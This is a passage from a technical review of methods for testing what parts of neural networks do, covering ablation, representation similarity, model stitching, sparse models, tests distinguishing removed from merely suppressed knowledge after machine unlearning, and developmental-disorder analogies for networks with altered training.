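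Otchy and colleagues distinguish instructive brain areas, which supply information or computation that a behaviour needs, from permissive areas, which only keep other areas in a state where they can work. Nif seems to be permissive for an adult's song, and the motor cortex for a learned lever sequence. But rats need the motor cortex to learn the sequence, so a part can matter for learning a task and not for performing it later.

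Ablating part of a neural network is more like the drug than the lesion, because the other weights stay fixed. A large drop in score may therefore mean only that later layers don't work properly on the altered input. Retraining lets those layers adjust, but it also trains the network further on the task. The animals' recovery suggests an intermediate test, in which the evaluator restores the usual scale of later activations without training the network on the task. In a network with BatchNorm, for example, the evaluator can recompute the stored averages on unlabelled inputs after the ablation. If most of the score returns, the removed part was probably permissive.

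Permanent lesions aren't generally a more reliable test. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* points out that they can make other areas degenerate, and recovery may mean another area has taken over. *Methods matter*, a guide to both techniques, gives an example from monkeys' eye movements. Destroying either of two areas that can direct the eyes causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Like GPT-2 Small's name movers, each area normally matters even though the animal can recover from losing only that one.

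### Matching parts of two networks

To check whether the remaining parts of a network trained without some block do the same jobs as before, an evaluator has to match components by what they do. Layer numbers are unreliable when the networks differ in depth, since layer 6 is halfway through a 12-layer network but three-quarters of the way through an 8-layer one. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary even in two networks of the same shape, so head 9.6 may copy names in one and do something unrelated in the other. To find the name-copying heads, for example, the evaluator can search the new network for heads that attend to the right name and whose removal lowers the network's score.

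Similarity scores avoid the need to match individual neurons. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher gives both networks the same inputs and, for each network, makes a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. After centring the tables, which removes the effect of the average activation, the researcher compares them:

CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

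K and L are the two tables, the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of K · K. The score is 1 if the tables have the same pattern. According to *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), CKA can find corresponding representations in networks that started from different random weights, but it can give distorted results when networks store several features in overlapping directions.

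The score also depends on how much data the researcher uses. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of spurious similarity at some ratios of features to samples. For instance, if two networks have random activations and far more neurons than inputs, all pairs of different inputs will be about equally dissimilar in both networks. The two tables will then be nearly identical and CKA will be close to 1, even though the networks' activations are unrelated. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) show that, in general, no method of estimating CKA from a sample can be right on average, and they propose a related distance that can be estimated without this bias.

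Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, which a high CKA doesn't show. The researcher feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of the other, through a small joining layer trained for the purpose. Many researchers have concluded that two networks represent similar information when the combined network does well.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this doesn't follow. They trained one network to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to tell ten plain colours apart, then used a joining layer to connect the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network. They trained and tested the joining layer on coloured images with no digits. The digit network alone scored 99.0% on digits, and the combination scored 100% on colours. The method also worked when they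 replaced the colour network's output with ten clusters of random numbers. The joining layer only has to map each cluster to activations that the digit network assigns to the right class.

Failed stitching is no more conclusive than success, since training may not have found a good joining layer. A match in depth can also mislead. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found that the late layers of one network could sometimes feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy, which suggests that two layers can be stitched successfully without doing the same job.

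*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network as a control, to show how much the joining layer can learn by itself. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations nearly match those for the image. They then train the joining layer on these artificial inputs to reproduce the second network's responses to them, and test it on ordinary images. If the first network relies on colour and the second on shape, an artificial input may have the right colours but no recognisable shape, so training on the second network's responses to it will help little with real images. This test reduced the false matches that Smith and colleagues had found,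 but Athanasiadis and colleagues designed it for image classifiers and for a narrower purpose than identifying a circuit.

### What a sparse model says about a dense one

Matching components is hardest when researchers train a special model to be easier to understand. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

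One of these circuits determines whether a piece of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the text. With only 12 nodes and 9 connections, the circuit shows clearly how a transformer can do the task, but the restriction on weights could have favoured a different solution from the one a dense model uses.

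Gao and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the findings apply to dense models. The first comes from a circuit in the sparse model that measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and lead the model to close too few brackets. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models also use some kind of average, but many different circuits could compute one.

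The researchers trained a new sparse model together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, predicting whether a line of code ends in a colon. This intervention is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it changes what the dense model does. However, training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so the result doesn't show that a sparse model trained separately would have the same circuit.

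Other results are a reason for caution about the sparse circuits themselves. Drori found that sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori also ranked the nodes of the full sparse models by how much damage ablating them did, and the extracted circuits left out many of the highest-ranked nodes. Drori suspects that the missing nodes mostly keep activations in their normal range. If so, they are permissive in Otchy and colleagues' sense, and a circuit could leave them out and still describe how the model computes the answer.

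Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so for now they are mainly a source of hypotheses. An evaluator who finds a quotation-mark circuit in a sparse model can look for a signal with the same role in a dense model, change it, and check whether the dense model's answer changes as expected from the circuit.

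## Telling a removed ability from a suppressed one

When a network no longer does a task, the ability may have been removed or only suppressed. The difference matters most in machine unlearning, where developers change a trained model so that it stops giving certain facts or using certain skills. Retraining without the relevant data would be the surest method, but it is too expensive for a large model. Developers usually fine-tune the existing model instead, then check that it no longer gives the answers.

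Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" to mean several different things. They would reserve the word for methods that leave a model close to one retrained without a specified set of data. Lowering the probability of an answer is suppression, scrambling the activations behind it is obfuscation, and training the model to decline the question is refusal. All of these can reduce a test score to zero. A retrained model might score above zero because it can guess or work out some of the answers. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean more complete removal.

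Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more precisely. Take a question nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the fact if the final weights would have been no different, apart from the usual randomness of training, had the other year been the right one. In symbols:

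I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the set of trained weights, and U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Nobody can calculate mutual information for a real language model, so evaluators use more limited tests to look for leftover information.

### Tests for a hidden answer

Suppose a model learned that an invented woman, Mara Veld, comes from Oslo, and after unlearning it names another city. Researchers mostly look for the missing fact in these ways:

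- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read the city from the residual stream. They record the stream at the end of the prompt, at one layer, for many people whose cities they know. The probe then scores each city by a weighted sum of the stream's entries. If it picks Oslo for Mara Veld, who was not among its training examples, the stream still contains her city in a form that a weighted sum can detect.
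- The logit lens applies the model's last step early. It takes the stream r after a middle layer k and puts it through the final normalisation and the output matrix W, so that the logits at that layer are W × Norm(r). If Oslo scores highly after layer 8 of 12 but not after layer 12, the last layers are suppressing it.
- The probability of the right answer can be informative even when another city wins. The evaluator looks up how much probability the model gives to "Oslo".
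- A relearning test measures how quickly training brings the answer back, compared with a never-taught model.

### Reference models with a known internal state

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked these tests on models known in advance to contain or lack the facts. The experiment used 156 invented people, each with a birth city from a list of 12. GPT-2 Small and a version of Qwen3 with 596 million parameters learned the cities of 108 of them, including 48 whose cities the models were later meant to forget. No model learned the cities of the other 48, who served as a control.

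Each language model had three kinds of reference version. The present model learned the cities and never went through unlearning. The never-taught models had the same training without the 48 people. To make the suppressed models, Kaleem froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to stop giving the 48 cities. The frozen layers produce the same output as in the present model for every prompt, so they still encode whatever they had encoded about the cities.

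Stronger unlearning also does more general damage, so Kaleem compared models that met the same limits. Each had to get at most 15% of the forgotten cities right, keep at least 80% of the present model's accuracy on the other people, and have a perplexity on ordinary sentences at most 1.2 times the present model's.

The table shows how well each test distinguished suppressed models from never-taught ones. The AUC is the chance that a forgotten person scores higher in the suppressed model than in the never-taught one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

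| Test | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, wording used in training | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Right answers, new wording | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Highest logit-lens reading in the middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |

Kaleem tested relearning by training a model on half of the forgotten people and measuring how much its accuracy improved on the other half, compared with the improvement after training on people from the control group. The results ranged from 0.65 to 0.80 across the two language models.

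An evaluator who only asked questions would have concluded that the suppressed models had forgotten the cities. The internal tests found the cities, but the experiment was small. The models had 124 million and 596 million parameters, and each fact was a single token. The experiment also tested only one way of hiding a fact, which left the lower layers unchanged. A method that changed every layer might hide facts where these tests can't find them.

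An apparent loss can come from the test itself. In an unpublished earlier version of the study, padding added to short prompts shifted every token's position. The present version of GPT-2 could get all 48 cities right, but it scored only 38% until Kaleem found the mistake.

### When probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the tests to two published unlearning methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for the forgotten facts in a random direction. A third method, gradient difference, never suppressed the cities without doing too much damage elsewhere. These are the AUCs for Qwen3, again compared with a never-taught model:

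| Qwen3 model | Linear probe at the last layer | Logit lens | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, three runs | 0.57–0.62 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU, one run | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

For RMU, the probe did no better than it would on a model that had never been trained on facts about these people. Yet the RMU model relearned their cities far more readily than such a model would, so the facts had left traces that a linear probe couldn't detect. Kaleem suggests that relearning may be fast because the weights are still close to those of the present model, even if the residual stream no longer carries a simple signal for the city.

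Kaleem reports the same disagreement for NPO, but the evidence is weaker. On a scale from 0 for the never-taught model to 1 for the present one, NPO scored 0.01 to 0.11 with a probe three-quarters of the way through the network and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. The relearning scale is probably unreliable because the present model already knows the cities and has little left to gain, and RMU scored 3.2 on it. By AUC, the last-layer probe and the relearning test gave almost the same result for NPO, and with 48 people, chance can shift an AUC by about 0.1. One of the two NPO runs on GPT-2 showed a clearer difference, with 0.69 for relearning and at most 0.61 for any probe.

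RMU on Qwen3 also barely met the limits for inclusion in the comparison, and two of the three NPO runs met them only after Kaleem relaxed the perplexity limit. The RMU result is still enough to rule out the common shortcut of stopping unlearning when a probe falls to chance and declaring the fact removed.

Measuring how far the activations have moved does not reliably distinguish removal from suppression either. Kaleem tested a rule that counts a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations for those facts moved at least 1.5 times as far as activations for control facts. LEACE, a procedure that removes everything a linear probe could detect about the city, failed the rule at every layer of GPT-2, while one of the suppressed Qwen3 models passed it at the last layer.

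### Answers that are too unlikely

A model that never learned where someone comes from should not give the right city an especially low probability compared with the wrong ones. The never-taught version of GPT-2 gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about one in 8,000. This is far below one in twelve, presumably because the model tends to be confident about a wrong city. After NPO, the average was −33 in one run and −36 in another, both less than one in a hundred trillion.

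Some of that fall was general damage. In the first NPO run, the log-probability of the right city was 15.9 lower than in the never-taught model for the control group, whom neither model had learned about. For the forgotten people it was 23.7 lower, so 7.8 of the fall was specific to them. Kaleem found such a specific fall in every model that had gone through unlearning, including the RMU model, in which the probe had detected nothing.

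This excessive suppression is a sign that information remains. If Oslo is by far the least likely of the 12 cities for Mara Veld, and general damage to the model doesn't explain this, the weights still distinguish her real birthplace from the other 11 cities. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the fact is still present. The test takes little compute because it needs only output probabilities, but the evaluator must have a model that was never taught the fact for comparison.

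Yang and Yeung (2026) showed in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* that a model can give an answer a normal probability and still know the fact. They took models that knew a set of invented facts and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers, which left the knowledge intact. In 12 of 45 cases, the answers happened to be about as likely as in a retrained model, and the altered model passed every test that relied only on its outputs.

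Leftover knowledge can also make an answer too likely. Yang and Yeung selected models that closely matched a retrained one on the wordings used during unlearning. On new wordings, the selected models' loss for the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below the never-taught level (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability), so they still gave the right answers too much probability. Kaleem cites this figure as another case of excessive suppression, but it indicates too little suppression. Yang and Yeung do report excessive suppression separately, for NPO and a simpler method. An evaluator should therefore use new wordings and treat a clear departure from the never-taught level in either direction as a warning.

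The evaluator needs more than one never-taught model to decide what counts as a clear departure. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining with the same data, the loss on individual facts typically shifted by up to about 0.9 nats, and by up to 2.9 in the least stable family of models, so differences of that size may be only variation between runs.

Using other unknown facts as the baseline takes less computation than retraining, but it fails if the model can predict the forgotten facts from what it keeps. On TOFU, a standard set of invented facts for unlearning research, a model retrained without the forgotten facts had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on them, while the loss on unrelated new questions was about 8. Compared with that baseline of unrelated questions, even a perfectly retrained model would wrongly appear to retain the forgotten facts.

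### Failed probes and restored signals

A failed probe may only mean that the probe was too simple. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a tiny network, which compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, to stop outputting one feature, B. When training could also change the compressing layer, a linear probe's AUC for detecting B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to chance. A more flexible classifier made of decision trees still reached 0.722. Adding a little noise to the four numbers lowered that to 0.502, so the remaining signal was real but weak.

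Their network also shows how a recovery can be false. With the squeezing layer fixed, suppression had pushed B's score below a cutoff, where the output is always zero. Restoring a single number, the bias added to that score, raised the output's AUC from 0.505 to 0.815. When Samanta and colleagues instead ignored the minus sign on the suppressed score, the output for B became much larger. But the network stored B and another feature, A, in opposite directions, so the output responded mainly to A and its AUC was 0.159. The false recovery is obvious only on inputs that don't contain B, so any recovery test should include such inputs.

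Recovery tests on image classifiers also need a control network that was never taught the class. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took features specific to one class, such as birds, from an original classifier and inserted them into a version that had unlearned the class. If that version recognised birds again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class. By this test, the class was still recoverable after most of the unlearning methods they examined.

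But Jang and colleagues also saw accuracy rise from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer, in a classifier they had fine-tuned without any photographs from the class. They attribute this to general pretraining, during which the classifier had probably already learned about birds. The inserted features may also have caused much of the rise, since they came from a model that could recognize the class, and the researchers amplified the difference tenfold. Separating these explanations would require repeating the test on a classifier whose pretraining had also left out birds.

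A model's internal activations can also be compared with those of retrained models, without inserting anything. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers from random weights on data that left out one class, to see how much such models naturally differ. On images of that class, the activations of another classifier retrained this way had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.800 with those of the ten. The average was 0.517 for a classifier that had unlearned the class and scored 0% on it.

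The gap shows that unlearning did not reproduce the effect of retraining, but it doesn't measure retained knowledge. Another method scored 0.087, and a third, which also ruined the classifier's other abilities, scored 0.017. General damage could explain scores that low. Yong and colleagues draw conclusions only when a model falls outside the retrained range, and don't treat falling inside it as proof of forgetting.

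### Relearning from other facts

Researchers used relearning tests for years without a reliable baseline. Like retraining after pruning, these tests could simply teach the model the forgotten facts again rather than recover suppressed knowledge.

Deeb and Roger avoided the second problem by training on some forgotten facts and testing on others. One of their sets paired 20th-century events with the years they happened. Learning the year of one event shouldn't reveal the year of another, so if training on some years brings back the others, the model must have kept them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 628 questions from each set and tested it on 157 others.

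For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the other questions returned to at least 88% of the original model's with all three unlearning methods tested. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, because the questions were multiple choice. Even so, the result was strong early evidence that popular unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge.

Invented birthdays allowed a comparison with a model that had never been taught the facts. After training on some of the birthdays, that model reached at most 31.2% on test questions about the rest, so the facts were close to independent. When a model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, less than 35% of the original accuracy could be recovered after two of the three unlearning methods, which is roughly what a never-taught model could manage. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than ordinary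 knowledge, and if it is, tests on invented facts, including Kaleem's, could overstate how thoroughly unlearning works in ordinary cases.

Deeb and Roger also built a model with hidden knowledge, two years before Kaleem did. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35% and returned to 83% in their test. They acknowledge that the test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different place, because exposing some facts would then not expose the rest. The test is also hard to apply to a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the others.

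### Skills the model was never taught

A network can relearn an ability quickly either because the ability was there all along or because everything else it has learned prepared it for the task, so fast relearning alone doesn't show that the ability was only suppressed. Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much difference this preparation makes in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*.

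Researchers trained language models on the moves of chess games. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, must respond. The models read these replies, but the researchers left them out of the loss, so the models never practised predicting them. When the researchers later put the replies back into the loss, the best-trained models learned to reply to check with 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a model starting from random weights needed. The researchers had first run 50 steps without the withheld moves to restore the optimiser. Including those steps, the range was 3.1% to 7.5%.

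These models had already learned much of what they needed from the rest of the game. A 64-million-parameter model without the training put about half its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king hadn't been in check. But when there were several legal replies, the one it rated highest matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. It could already rank the legal replies and mainly had to learn to put less probability on other moves. The first million tokens of training shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check and left its ranking of the legal replies unchanged.

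Models that had once had the skill were faster still. Marosi and Antal took fully trained models and removed the skill, either by unlearning or by continuing their training without the replies to check. Starting from the same score on the skill, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as these models to regain it. The following invented figures show how the choice of baseline changes the conclusion:

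| Model | Tokens needed to learn replies to check |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 100 million |
| Good at chess, never taught to reply to check | 500,000 |
| Taught to reply to check, then made to forget | 50,000 |

Suppose a developer claims to have removed a skill from a model, and the model regains it after training on 400,000 tokens. A model starting from random weights needs 250 times as many, but this is still weak evidence that the skill was only hidden, because a trained model that was never taught the skill learns it almost as fast. Regaining the skill after only 50,000 tokens would be much stronger evidence that it was hidden.

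### Matching on general progress

The never-taught model has to be about as good at everything else as the model being tested, because better models learn missing skills faster. Marosi and Antal matched models by background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld material. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on web text, withholding the answers to which city is a country's capital. Starting from three successively later points in training, the model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% as many tokens to learn those answers as it did from random weights. An evaluator who compared a finished model with a never-taught model that was only half trained could mistake the finished model's general progress for a hidden ability.

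General progress might also make a network quicker to learn anything. To test this, Marosi and Antal created an artificial rule by shuffling the names of the moves, so that the right answer in check was the move that the shuffle assigned to the real reply. The shuffle was always the same, so the rule was learnable, and networks starting from random weights took almost equally long to learn either rule. But the chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the shuffled rule as for the real one. Most of their advantage therefore came from knowledge of chess that suited the real replies.

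In another of their tests, models that had unlearned replies to check resumed ordinary training, which still included no such replies. Those that had unlearned through one common method recovered most of the skill within 12 steps. When the king was in check, they put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes rather than moves that left the king under attack. Models that had never been taught the skill changed by less than three percentage points. This seems especially good evidence of suppression, because the training contained nothing from which a model could have relearned the skill so quickly.

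Models that once had a skill do not always relearn it much faster than never-taught models learn it. For matching verbs to their subjects in web text, never-taught models needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as many tokens as models that had once had the skill, so at the lower end they learned slightly faster. After removal, the previously taught models still performed well above the never-taught level, so a relearning test could have missed an ability that was still partly visible. Before relying on the test, an evaluator should measure how much faster previously taught models usually relearn each kind of skill.

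### Traces of a forgotten language

Even in a fair comparison, faster relearning may come from something more basic than the lost ability. People adopted abroad as young children usually forget their first language, but some relearn its sounds unusually quickly as adults. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated this with speech-recognition models by training on German recordings, then switching entirely to French.

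The model soon lost its German. After it had trained on French for 4,000 steps, the researchers connected its speech-processing layers to the output layers of a German model. The combination predicted 25.9% of the next word fragments correctly, barely more than the 25.4% it predicted when the sound was scrambled. But when training on German resumed, the model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model previously trained only on French.

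Learning any other language first might have had the same effect, so Plantinga and colleagues also tested models trained first on English and then on French. The model first trained on German was still 12.8% faster, which means its early training had left a trace specific to German.

The trace was mainly in the lowest four of the 12 speech-processing layers, which handle basic patterns of sound. A probe of those layers identified German speech sounds more accurately than a probe of a model without early German training. Replacing those layers with the same layers from a French-only model reduced the relearning advantage more than replacing later layers did. This suggests that the model had kept some useful sound patterns but lost most of the German it had built on them.

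A saving of 14% is also much smaller than the fivefold to twentyfold difference in chess, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. An evaluator who finds a small relearning advantage can conclude that the earlier training had some lasting effect, but needs other evidence to claim that the original ability is still there.

### Fast suppression, slow loss

How long the unlearning lasts can also matter. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar with several equivalent ways to express each symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the rules.

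The models soon stopped generating expressions with the other rules, but they could still process them. When one appeared in the context, a model treated it like its permitted equivalent and predicted the rest of the sequence almost as well as possible. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the difference by the way training steps add up. Fine-tuning pushes the output steadily away from the dropped rules, so after t steps at learning rate η, the weights have moved a distance proportional to η × t. The representations of those rules get no steady push, only random disturbances that partly cancel, so the distance grows as η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore:

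- for suppressing the output, proportional to d/η
- for losing the representations, proportional to (d/η)²

Halving the learning rate should double the time fine-tuning takes to suppress an ability and quadruple the time it takes to remove it. Experiments at three learning rates closely matched this prediction. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate is therefore more likely to leave a hidden ability intact, much as it preserved the shortcut in Lubana and colleagues' image classifiers.

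The same sequence occurred in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone, but the two stages were closer together. The model stopped writing French well within the first 100 steps, while its French representations began to deteriorate only after about 100. It recovered French at once if French text returned before that deterioration began, but relearning was much harder afterward. Two evaluators testing the model a few hundred steps apart could therefore both find no French in its output, yet correctly reach different conclusions about whether it still had the ability. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in larger models that generate code, but only in some cases.

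## Testing networks whose training was altered

Altered training affects a computation while it forms, whereas ablation and pruning damage one that has already formed. Leaving something out of training can therefore change how the rest of the network develops. The resulting model is hard to match to the original because it may differ in more than the missing part.

Researchers alter training to test whether a network needs a structure to learn an ability. Ablation tests only whether a trained network needs that structure to use the ability. The two results can differ, as they did for Tian's long-range blocks.

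### Residual normality

Psychologists met this problem in children with reading difficulties. Adults who lose the ability to read made-up words after a brain injury, like one of the patients Bullinaria describes, could read normally before. So it is reasonable to describe them as having a normal system with one damaged part, the route that turns letters into sounds. Some children have the same difficulty without any injury. Many researchers similarly explained that these children's letter-to-sound route had failed to develop, while their route for recognising whole words had developed normally.

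Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, use the term "residual normality" for the assumption that when one part of a system fails to develop, the rest still develops normally and independently. They think this is unlikely in most cases, though they don't claim it is always false, and they want evidence for it. For example, a child whose letter-to-sound route develops badly may rely on whole words from the start, and the whole-word route may then develop differently too.

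The assumption can also stop researchers from looking further. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, scored in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition, and some researchers concluded that this ability had developed normally. Closer tests showed that people with the syndrome, unlike those without it, were better at recognising faces by a single feature than by the arrangement of features.

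### Early and late damage

To find out what development contributes, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith applied the same kinds of damage to a small network before and after training. The network learned the past tenses of 500 verbs in an artificial language modelled on English; 410 took a regular ending and 90 were exceptions like "hit", "hide" and "go". The undamaged network got every practised verb right and applied the regular rule correctly to 77% of new verbs.

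| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Removing 80% lowered accuracy on regular verbs to about 90% | Removing 2.5% had the same effect |
| Adding noise to the hidden units | The network learned nothing at a noise level of 0.2 | The network still got some verbs right at 0.7 |
| Making units respond more sharply | Little effect | Accuracy on exceptions fell from 100% to 30% |

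The last row is the easiest to explain. Each unit's output is 1 / (1 + e^(−input/T)), and a smaller T makes the response sharper. An input of 1 gives an output of 0.73 when T is 1 and 0.98 when T is 0.25. A trained network has adjusted its weights to the gentler response, so lowering T disrupts it. A network trained with the sharper response from the start can learn weights a quarter as large, which cancels the change exactly.

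Even when early and late damage looked alike, they affected regular verbs and exceptions to different degrees. Noise during training lowered accuracy to 90% on regular verbs and 69% on exceptions that change a vowel. Noise added after training lowered it to 87% and 79%. Regular verbs resemble one another and are far more numerous, so they took up most of the learning capacity of a network with noisy units. Noise added after training disturbs hidden units that all the verbs share.

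Networks damaged early also had 5,000 passes through the verbs to adapt after the damage, while those damaged late had none. Some critics raised this, and Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accepted that it was a simplification. The experiment therefore shows that learning can compensate for damage, but not that a young network compensates better than a mature one given the same amount of retraining.

Their second simulation tested residual normality directly, using a network with two routes from input to output. The direct route had no hidden units and was better suited to regular verbs, while the indirect route had 20 hidden units, which helped with exceptions. After ordinary training, the network relied more on the direct route for regular verbs and more on the indirect route for exceptions, although each route contributed to both.

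When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith removed most of the indirect route before training, the direct route processed more of the exceptions and lost a little of its usual ability. Accuracy on regular verbs was 99% after they removed 60% of the indirect route's connections, and 95% after they removed 90%. An evaluator who saw the 99% would probably conclude that the direct route had developed normally, although it was also processing exceptions that the indirect route would usually process.

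They then built a version that ensured residual normality by training the direct route only on regular verbs and the indirect route only on exceptions. Early damage to the indirect route produced much the same scores in both versions, poor on exceptions and good on regular verbs. Whether the undamaged route was normal therefore could not be judged from the scores alone.

### The replies

Levine, Regier and Solomon (2002) agreed with the critique and suggested that residual normality may never have been fully viable. McClelland and Lupyan went further. They used the first simulation's network and verbs to produce a double dissociation without separate mechanisms. In one version they removed 80% of the connections before training. In another they left the network intact but deleted the regular ending from the training answers 60% of the time, to imitate a child who often can't hear it.

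| Version | Regular verbs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often missing from the answers | 38% | 97% |

Yet the normal network uses a single set of hidden units for both kinds of verb. The last version scored low because most of its training examples lacked the ending, not because any part of it was broken or missing.

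In replies published with the paper, other commentators defended residual normality. Cooper noted that both simulations used similar networks and the same learning method, which was already known to compensate for early damage, so the simulations are weak evidence about brains or about learning systems in general. This objection matters less to someone evaluating neural networks, because transformers also learn by sending errors back through all their parts.

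Ramus offered evidence from a study in which he and his colleagues gave 16 adults with dyslexia a ten-hour set of tests. All 16 had difficulty with the sounds of speech, and five had no other problem that the tests found. Ramus called this a clear demonstration of residual normality. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith replied that adults may have compensated for earlier problems, and that researchers would need to follow children from infancy. The tests were thorough, but they measured performance, while the dispute is about whether normal performance comes from normal development.

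Temple and Clahsen objected that nobody had found a developmental disorder in which the mind contained a different mechanism. In their view, people with Williams syndrome use one of the two normal methods of recognising faces and lack the other. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith answered that brain activity differs even when people with the syndrome use the supposedly normal method. Similarly, an altered network that still does its task may rely on the part of the usual mechanism that did develop, or on something an ordinary network doesn't have.

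Residual normality is more plausible in some cases than in others. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith describe a network with one channel for what an object looks like and another for where it is. If the "where" channel fails early, the "what" channel can't replace it, because it receives almost no information about position. Similarly, a transformer's MLP layers could not take over all the work of its attention heads, because they don't move information between tokens. But one attention head can easily learn to do what another does, so an evaluator should expect the remaining heads to develop differently if some are blocked during training.

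### Penalising attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model needs a particular structure to learn grammar. They trained versions of BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical links. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may connect "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". The researchers call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

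In ordinary training, the structure appeared suddenly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model's score rose on BLiMP, a test of whether a model can tell which of two similar sentences is grammatical. This order suggests that the structure made the improvement in grammar possible, but something else could have caused both.

To test this, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

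total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words)

For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalizes attention between grammatical neighbours, and a negative λ rewards it. If a text contained 500 linked pairs with an average γ of 0.6, a λ of 0.001 would add 0.001 × 500 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the loss.

They trained each version with three random seeds. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

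| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | Other language tasks (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

With the penalty in place throughout, neither the structure nor the grammar score rose suddenly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities to develop. The table supports a weaker claim, because the penalised models learned a good deal of grammar without the usual structure. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, and these models scored 17 points above that, about 71% of the ordinary models' 24-point margin. Chen and colleagues also note that models eventually find other ways to represent some of these abilities.

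Encouraging the structure left the grammar score unchanged and made the model worse at predicting words. Among ordinary models trained from different seeds, the strength of the structure was unrelated to grammatical ability. One explanation is that the structure only has to reach a certain strength. In the models where it was encouraged, the grammar score began to rise before the structure had finished developing.

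### Competing strategies and the timing of the penalty

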